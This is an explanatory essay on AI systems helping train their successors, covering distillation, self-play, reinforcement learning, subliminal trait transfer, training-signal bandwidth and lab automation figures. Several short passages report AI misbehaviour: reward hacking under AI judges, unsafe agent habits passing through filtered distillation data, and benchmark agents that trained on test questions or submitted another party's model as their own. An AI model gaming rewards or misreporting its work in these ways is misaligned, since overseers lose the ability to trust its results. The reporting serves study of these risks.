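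The example also assumes that all the problems are equally hard for the teacher, but real problems vary in difficulty. R1 solves 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems at the first attempt. If it had that chance on every problem, a handful of attempts would be enough to solve them all, yet when DeepSeek allowed it 64 attempts at each, it solved only 90 per cent. Filtering could have taught a student to always solve the problems that R1 sometimes solves, but it would have added nothing for the tenth that R1 never solved.

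### Self-play, from Go to language models

The best-known program to improve without a human teacher is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. The original AlphaGo had started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go, and it played only against itself. Its network took a board position and produced a probability pₐ for every move a, along with an estimate v of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to look ahead through many possible continuations, which gave a better set of move probabilities, πₐ. With z as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training then reduced

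(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small term that kept the weights from growing too large. The second part is the distillation loss again, except that the teacher is now the network combined with the search. The network learned to pick at a glance the moves that it had previously needed a search to find, and the next search started from a better network. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered standard sequences of moves that people had developed over centuries, and found some that were new to them.

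The rules of Go made this possible because they provide a complete check that takes very little compute. They determine which moves are legal, what position results from each and who has won, so a computer can play millions of games without outside information. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage.

DeepSeek tried a similar search on text, dividing answers into steps and exploring different continuations, but ran into two difficulties. There are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game. The search also needs a network to estimate how promising a half-finished answer is, and DeepSeek found that network hard to train.

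A simpler method worked better. In training a model that it named R1-Zero, DeepSeek had it write 16 solutions to each problem, used a program to check them, and compared each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring a separate formatting reward. If a fifth of the attempts succeed, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct solution gets +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Gradient steps then make the correct solutions more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, this reward does not change the model. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent without any human-written solutions in this stage of training.

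Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a pretrained network. DeepSeek had trained that network on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and got no real improvement when it tried the same reinforcement learning method on smaller networks. People also supplied the problems that R1-Zero trained on.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes that last dependence. One model proposes tasks and solves them. In the version that *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, the tasks are about computer code, and running the code establishes the correct answer, much as the rules of Go determine who wins. The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing tasks that are difficult but still possible to learn from.

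For more open-ended requests, *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has the model alternate between a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger's reward rises as the solver's average score falls, so it learns to write requests the solver answers badly. Gibberish that nobody could answer well would also bring a high reward, so the training includes a penalty to prevent it. Something still has to score the answers, though, and no program can do that for an essay or a piece of advice.

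### When no program can check the answer

If there is no checker in the earlier example and the student trains on all 16,000 solutions, it learns to be right about 20 per cent of the time, like its teacher. A developer could instead ask another AI model to judge the solutions. If this judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct solutions but also 30 per cent of the wrong ones, it keeps 2,880 correct solutions and 3,840 wrong ones. This raises the correct share of the training set from 20 to 43 per cent, but most of the set is still wrong.

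A judge that accepts only 5 per cent of the wrong solutions raises the share of correct solutions in the training set to 82 per cent. But if the teacher moves on to problems that it solves one time in a hundred, the same judge leaves a training set that is only 15 per cent correct, because wrong solutions now far outnumber right ones. For teaching to keep working as the problems get harder, the judge has to get better as well. The wrong solutions it accepts are also the more convincing ones, so the student learns to make mistakes that are harder to detect.

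Developers use AI judges widely because many requests have no single correct answer. In AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of human raters. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek showed its earlier model V3 a request with two possible responses and asked which was better. It did this four times for each pair, with the responses in random order, because AI judges can favour a response for its position. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score, and made sure the preferred responses were not longer overall than the rejected ones. DeepSeek then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train R1's reward model.

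R1's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during the last stage of training, which included the reward model's scores. Its result on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The mathematics results hardly changed. The gains are large, but both tests use an AI model as judge, so they partly measure whether one AI judge agrees with another.

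DeepSeek used the preference scores for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without giving better answers. The company had fewer problems with AI judges that compared a short answer with a known correct one. For tasks without a reliable signal, it still relied on people to write or check the examples.

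### Weak teachers and strong students

A model that teaches a more capable successor is a weaker model supervising a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studied this arrangement to learn how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. The small model labelled examples of a task, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trained on the labels. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 this way, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher but worse than it could with correct labels.

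Burns and his colleagues' explanation was that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only need to bring it out. The strong model should therefore be able to depart from its teacher's labels where they are wrong, and they added a term to the loss that encouraged this.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors. In this arrangement, the extra ability comes from the student's own pretraining. An AI teacher can help a successor use what it has learned, but something else has to make the successor's pretraining better than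 the teacher's.

### Faults that pass through a filter

A checker that looks only at whether an answer is correct may miss other things that the student picks up. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
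2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal, even though it was trained only on numbers. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

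Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, and so from the same weights, but not when they started from different ones. In their theoretical account, a preference for cats corresponds to a small shift in the teacher's weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to produce those numbers will tend to shift in the same direction, and so acquire the preference. If the student starts from different weights, learning the same numbers need not move it toward that preference.

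Later experiments suggest that a shared base helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students developed a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the typical increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, the figures were 14 per cent and 2.5 points. With on-policy distillation, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This method gives the student access to the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. Removing those names from the loss greatly weakened the effect.

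Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training, and the figure for wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million of them.

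Harmful traits may be passed on in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that AI agents inherited a teacher's habit of first trying a particular command that changes file permissions, even though the researchers had kept only examples that looked safe. Testing the teacher may not be enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preference had entered their own training data.

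A developer whose models teach their successors probably faces the greatest risk when it fine-tunes a new version from the same base, and less risk when it pretrains the successor from scratch. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) measured only one round of teaching, so it does not show whether small effects add up over several. Such a buildup would differ from the gradual loss of quality that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output, because a student can inherit a trait like this without getting worse at its tasks.

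## How much a network can learn from each example

An AI teacher can write examples and score answers far faster than people can, but if its student learns only a little from each example, a faster teacher may not make it learn any faster. This objection is about learning bandwidth, the amount of usable information a network takes in per example, attempt or unit of computation. Learning bandwidth differs from hardware bandwidth, the rate at which data moves within and between chips during training. Better connections between chips could shorten a training run, but the network would learn no more from each example.

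The objection is right about speed. If a student needs a million examples, a teacher that can write a billion in the same time is no more useful than one that can write only a million. But a teacher also chooses the examples and the form of the feedback, and both affect how many examples the student needs.

### Bits per attempt and bits per token

Information theory measures information in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so unlikely events carry more. If a student succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

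−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50 per cent. At 10 per cent the reward carries 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent only about 0.08, because nearly every attempt fails and the failure was predictable. The length of the attempt makes no difference. A student that writes a hundred pages before failing gets no more information from the reward than one that writes a single line.

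A student that rarely finds the right answer gets much more information from seeing it than from a reward. If a problem has only one right answer, and the student gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the answer carries 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as a reward does on average. At 50 per cent, both carry one bit. A teacher can give the student more information per example by supplying answers to hard problems, or by choosing problems that the student solves about half the time.

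In pretraining, every token gives the network something to learn from. Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), puts the upper limit at about 16 bits per token for an untrained network, since the next token could be any of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the network has learned how common each token is, the limit falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining only 3 bits remain, because the context makes the next token easier to predict. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they receive a reward, and Ord guesses that an AI agent writes about a million on tasks that take a person an hour or two. If the reward provides one bit per attempt, that is a ten-thousandth of a bit per token for the reasoning model and a millionth for the agent. He concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour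 of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Richer feedback could narrow this gap. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates the most information that various kinds of feedback could carry. The table lists its figures beside Ord's estimate for pretraining, with each spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

| Signal | Information | Bits per token of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.000008 |
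| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 50% | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | up to 3.3 bits | 0.0003 |
| Score stored as a 16-bit number | up to 16 bits | 0.0016 |
| Written feedback of 1,024 tokens | up to 17,600 bits | 1.8 |
| Next token, for most of pretraining | about 3 bits per token | 3 |

The figure for written feedback is far too high, because it treats all 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely at every position. At 3 bits per token, the same feedback would carry about 3,000 bits, still far more than any score. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer-grained score, even one stored in 32 bits.

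In distillation, the teacher's full output distribution also provides a signal at every token, and this signal is more precise than text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a picture that a teacher classifies as a dog with probability 0.9, a wolf with 0.06, a fox with 0.02 and a cat with 0.0001. A student that saw only labels drawn at random from these probabilities would need about 10,000 of them before "cat" came up once. With the full distribution, the student learns from a single example that the dog looks 200 times more like a fox than like a cat. The number of bits it gains this way shrinks as its own probabilities approach the teacher's.

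The totals for a whole training run are just as unequal. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calculates that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during its reinforcement learning. The rewards therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. If each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the same network's pretraining carried 3 bits, pretraining supplied 44 trillion bits, about eight million times as many. Yet R1-Zero improved greatly at competition mathematics during its reinforcement learning.

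### Why so few bits can be enough

One explanation is that nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task, while most of the information in text does not. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post replying to Ord, argues that pretraining trains the model to predict every token, including the many that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. The gradients from those tokens are mostly noise for any particular task. Reinforcement learning provides far fewer bits, but all of them move the model towards success at that task. The post reports that ten steps are often enough for a strong gain.

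The post also claims that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the text is the same and every token carries a signal. If this is right, the number of bits cannot be what matters most. But the post offers no measurements to support the comparison.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much capacity a network needs to store what it learns. It used LoRA, which trains only a set of added weights called an adapter, and varied the adapter's size. In supervised fine-tuning, the smaller adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest adapter did as well as training all the weights. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the smallest adapter had three million. The reinforcement learning run made about 320,000 attempts, and the reward for each carried at most one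 bit, so the rewards carried less information in total than the adapter could store.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, each scaling a fixed, random pattern of changes across the weights of Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of school-level word problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning on example solutions raised it to only 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84 per cent.

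Morris and colleagues explain the difference much as the blog post does. Imitation doesn't separate the features of a solution that matter from those that don't, so the student has to store the wording along with the method. Rewards let the student compare several attempts at the same problem, so whatever the successful ones have in common adds up and the rest cancels out.

A change of 26 bytes is too small to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. It may even have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers for similar results. The size of the gain is also in some doubt, because another table in the paper gives the Qwen model a score of 88.2 per cent on the same problems before this training.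 Across six mathematics tests of varying difficulty, though, training 196 numbers still produced 87 per cent of the improvement that came from training all seven billion weights. Nobody has shown the same for subjects outside mathematics.

These results weaken the objection for skills the student almost has, but not for knowledge it lacks. The blog post acknowledges that reinforcement learning could not teach a network a language from scratch, because that takes too many bits, and that it works only when the starting model already succeeds occasionally. It describes midtraining as a way to get the model to that point, using text that resembles the task and provides a signal at every token.

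Ord expects the shortage of bits to limit how broadly models improve. Pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that their developers had not specifically aimed for, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks developers choose. For a loop in which AI builds AI, task length is probably a greater concern. A research project takes far longer than a competition problem, so a single verdict at the end gives even less information per unit of computation. A teacher that could judge the intermediate steps would help a great deal, provided its judgments were right.

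In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer must use 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation on its answers. The research organization Epoch AI replies, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

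### How much a network can hold

Besides its learning bandwidth, which is a rate, a network has a limit on how much it can store in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small networks on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to discover, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

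Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the whole dataset using the network's predictions. This reduction is the amount the network had memorized. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the amount stopped rising. A network with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.

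Networks with 100,000 to 20 million 16-bit weights had a measured capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

The figure also depends on the kind of data and training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, which came from networks trained on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained a different family of networks on random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

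The K2 Team's largest model has roughly 379 billion weights, so it could store about 1.4 trillion bits if the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds for very large networks, which nobody has checked directly. At 3 bits per token, its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 45 trillion bits, so the network could have kept only a small part of that information. The loss is smaller than it seems, because a rule takes up much less room than the cases it covers, so a network that can do arithmetic doesn't need to memorize sums. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that networks memorized individual passages until they were full, and only then began to learn patterns that carried over to new text.

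The estimate also affects Ord's argument. He supported his figure of 3 bits per token by noting that GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, has about 3 bits of storage for each token. But that assumes about 30 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 could store only 0.36 bits per token. That is still 3,600 times as much as one bit per 10,000 tokens, so the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning remains very large.

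Capacity does not currently limit reinforcement learning. The 5.3 million bits of R1-Zero's rewards would fit into a network with 1.5 million weights. For pretraining, a developer can add capacity by making the successor larger, although each token then takes more computation.

### What an ideal teacher could save

Machine-teaching theory concerns how few examples a student would need if the teacher already knew the answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses the example of a threshold hidden on a line from 0 to 1. Points below the threshold have the label 0, and points at or above it have the label 1. The student has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

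With randomly chosen points, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples. The threshold could be anywhere in the gap between the closest points on either side, and n random points leave gaps of about 1/n. A student that chooses its own questions needs about ten. It asks for the label at 0.5, which rules out half the line, then keeps asking about the middle of what remains. Ten such questions narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

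Measuring the information in bits helps explain the difference. Picking out one of a thousand positions takes about ten bits. The student that asks its own questions gets one bit from each answer. The thousand random labels carry only about ten bits in total, because the student could have predicted nearly all of them from the others. The teacher conveys the same ten bits through the positions of its two points. A well-taught student still needs all the information, but its teacher avoids examples that only cover what the student already knows.

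This result overstates what a teacher could do for a large network. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) assumes a teacher that knows both the finished model and exactly how the student learns. Nobody has the finished model for a successor that is supposed to surpass its teacher. Classic teaching theory also assumes a student that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples and immediately discards the rest. A neural network adjusts its weights a little at each step and may need to see a fact many times before it can reproduce it. The 2015 paper extends the theory to students that learn by optimization, but only for linear models, which are far simpler than a language model.

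The threshold is also a single number, whereas much of what a language model learns is facts that do not follow from one another, like the entries in a telephone directory. No choice of examples can teach a thousand unrelated telephone numbers in fewer bits than the numbers contain. The advantage of asking questions also depends on reliable answers. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states this advantage for labels without errors, and with the halving method one wrong label sends the student to the wrong half of the line.

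An AI teacher could therefore save the most training where the student's current training is repetitive or badly matched to its level. The threshold example and the experiments with tiny updates don't measure how much of a frontier model's training is like this.

### Sharing weights instead of teaching

All of this assumes that the teacher can communicate only through examples and feedback. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) makes this an explicit rule, because otherwise the teacher could tell the learner the threshold. People have to teach this way because nobody can copy the connections of one brain into another, but the connections of one neural network can sometimes be copied into another.

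Hinton has long pointed out this difference. He estimates that a spoken sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information, according to Stellar Moments' summary of one of his lectures. Copies of a digital model can instead each process different data, compute changes to their weights, and all adopt the average of those changes. In an interview quoted by CEOInterviews, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. At 100 bits each, that would be ten billion sentences. One person saying a sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say them all. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he calls such models millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

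The comparison is based on how much data the copies send, which may be far more than they learn. If 26 bytes can hold a useful change to a model with seven billion weights, most of a trillion-bit update could be redundant. Sharing also saves time rather than computation, since a thousand copies get through a thousand datasets sooner than one copy would but use about as much computation in total. Developers already use this kind of sharing in large training runs, where many chips hold copies of the same network, each processes part of the batch, and the software averages their gradients. The present pace of AI progress therefore already includes the advantage Hinton describes.

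Averaging works only if the copies are the same model, as Hinton (2023) notes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. The same condition applies to passing knowledge from one generation to the next. If the successor has the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections, the developer can copy the old weights and continue training from there. The successor starts with all of its predecessor's knowledge and faults, and only has to learn what is new. Generations that differ only in their post-training can work this way.

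A successor with a new architecture usually can't reuse the old network's weights. The effect of each weight depends on the weights around it, and if the new network has different kinds of layers, the old weights have no corresponding place in it. Even two networks with identical architectures may store the same knowledge in different places if they started from different random weights, so averaging their weights would generally damage what both had learned.

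Some design changes allow partial reuse of the old model's weights. For example, a developer can insert an extra layer that at first passes its input on unchanged, so the enlarged network gives the same answers as before until further training changes the new layer. Redesigning the existing layers doesn't allow this kind of reuse. The successor then has to learn from the old model's outputs or from the original data, and the limits on how much it can learn from each example apply in full. An AI system that finds a better architecture may therefore have to train its successor for much longer than one that finds a better way to fine-tune the existing weights.

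## How much of the work of building a model AI does now

An AI model working as a researcher may do anything from writing a few lines of code for an engineer to deciding what the next model should look like. A Chinese preprint from September 2026, not yet peer-reviewed, divides this range into five levels. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems take over more of it at the higher levels. In most published experiments, people choose the goal and a way to score progress towards it, and the AI looks for changes that raise the score.

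### Searching for faster training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches in this way for better computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A programmer writes instructions for the task and supplies a program to start from, along with an evaluator that scores other programs.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
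3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

The system also uses differences between programs, for example in length or complexity, to keep the search from settling too early on variations of one idea.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which relies on the Gemini family of language models for its proposals, to improve the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrices, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Because Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's training, this was already recursive self-improvement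 on Ord's broad definition.

The saving was small because the kernel took up little of the run. A program that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that shortened the whole run by 1 per cent, the kernel had accounted for only about 5 per cent of it, so even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only that much. A developer would need about 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent to halve the training time (log 0.5 / log 0.99). Speeding up this kernel could provide about five of them, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere in the software.

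A 1 per cent saving is still worthwhile on a run that uses thousands of chips. DeepMind also said that optimizing a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

Google's researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to design probes for a safety system. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best possible probe. People did a good deal of the surrounding work. They designed the environment, tried a small run, and compared the results on held-out data with the scores AlphaEvolve had been raising. The held-out results lagged behind, so they had to find out why before starting a larger run, and then fix bottlenecks in the computing.

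Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a similar search in 2026 on nanochat, a small language model that one person can afford to train. Towards AI's *GPT-5.4 and the Arrival of AI Self-Improvement?* describes how his AI agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment, checks whether the result on held-out data has improved, and repeats. After about two days, the agent had found around 20 changes whose benefits added up, cutting the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

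Each change saved about 0.6 per cent on average. Six rounds as productive as this one would halve the training time, but later rounds would probably save less, because the agent would already have made the easy changes.

The agent found its changes on a network with 12 layers, and they also worked on one with 24. The K2 Team relied on the same kind of transfer when it used small networks to choose the batch size for its largest model. If such changes carry over to much larger networks, a developer can find them on a small network and use them to save computation on a large one. Doubling the number of layers is only a modest test of that, since the largest models need many thousands of times as much computation as nanochat.

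Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told ABC News that efforts like Karpathy's have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks the AI companies are now much closer to such leaps. Minor improvements might be enough for progress to compound, provided they don't run out.

### Larger gains on easier targets

Anthropic has compared its Claude models over time by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, its best model made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, the best result was about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

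A 52-fold speedup cuts training time by about 98%, while AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's by 1%. Most of the difference probably comes from the starting code. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the code is very inefficient to begin with, and Google's engineers had been tuning Gemini's software for years. Every model in Anthropic's comparison starts from the same slow code, so the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup measures how much better the models have become at this kind of work. A developer whose own code was that slow could get the speedup only once.

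*PostTrainBench*, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in early 2026, tests whether an agent can produce a better model, rather than the same model sooner through faster code. The agent gets a small pretrained network, a benchmark to improve on, access to the web and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. It gets no suggested method, so it has to find or generate its own training data and decide how to train the network.

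The best agent's models scored 23.2 per cent on average across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same networks. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they had to make a model that was good at many things. The agent could concentrate on one benchmark at a time, which sometimes let it get a higher score. On a test of how well a model calls software tools, one agent brought a Gemma model from Google to 89 per cent, against 67 per cent for Google's own version.

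Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that somebody else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. As with reward hacking, a person has to notice this. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the averages are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

### What the laboratories count

Unlike benchmarks, the companies' own figures cover real work on successor models, but they are harder to interpret because each company decides what to count.

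The best-known figure is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, which was above 80 per cent in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has passed the company's required checks and become part of its shared software. But this share does not show who had the idea or how much the code mattered. If an engineer works out a design, asks Claude for the code, rejects two versions and accepts the third, all of the merged code is counted as Claude's.

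Nor does writing 80 per cent of the code make research five times as fast. If AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, and everything else takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and the rest reading, planning and waiting for experiments. If Claude now does 80 per cent of the coding instantly, p is 0.24 and the work as a whole goes about 1.3 times as fast.

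In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to ABC News, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. This covers more of a researcher's job than writing code does, since Claude has to work out the intermediate steps. But someone at Anthropic still writes the prompt, and so decides that the task is worth doing.

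By the same formula, if Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if the tasks it leads are the quick ones. Anthropic says it used its own models to sort the work into categories, so the figure also depends on how accurately Claude classified its own contribution.

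In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people at length. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the engineers could fully hand over up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the later 26 per cent, because the survey recorded engineers' impressions of their own tasks, while the later figure comes from a model's ratings of research and development across the company.

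In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. That figure excludes tasks that agents failed even with help.

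OpenAI has also begun to have AI models do part of the work of supervising a successor's training, which people used to do. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company calls GPT-6 Astra its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. This could mean watching the run for faults, as the K2 Team's engineers did when the loss jumped, or teaching the model by scoring its answers.

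### OpenAI's "High" rating

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with this rating. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reports the rating.

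The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, corresponds to a self-improving loop. A model reaches it if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. Astra's High rating therefore does not imply that it can build its successor.

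OpenAI used five tests to decide:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives the code and logs of experiments that failed at OpenAI, and has to find the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that has to give the same output as an existing one in less time.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy.
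- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained language model at a given task, with a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the resulting predictions against reference solutions.

A program can score most of this work directly. None of the tests requires the model to decide which research is worth doing. thezvi calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump, but thinks the five tests give a good enough picture only when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model.

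Sol did not reach the High level, although it is nearly as good as Astra at ordinary programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This kind of coding test probably does not measure whatever separates the two models in research.

### What outsiders found

Companies have reason to exaggerate these figures to impress investors, but also to understate them, because a high rating obliges them to take precautions. Few outsiders have had a chance to check the figures.

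METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered it weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much research could speed up before AI had fully automated it.

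METR's own research gave it reason to distrust surveys. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract). The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

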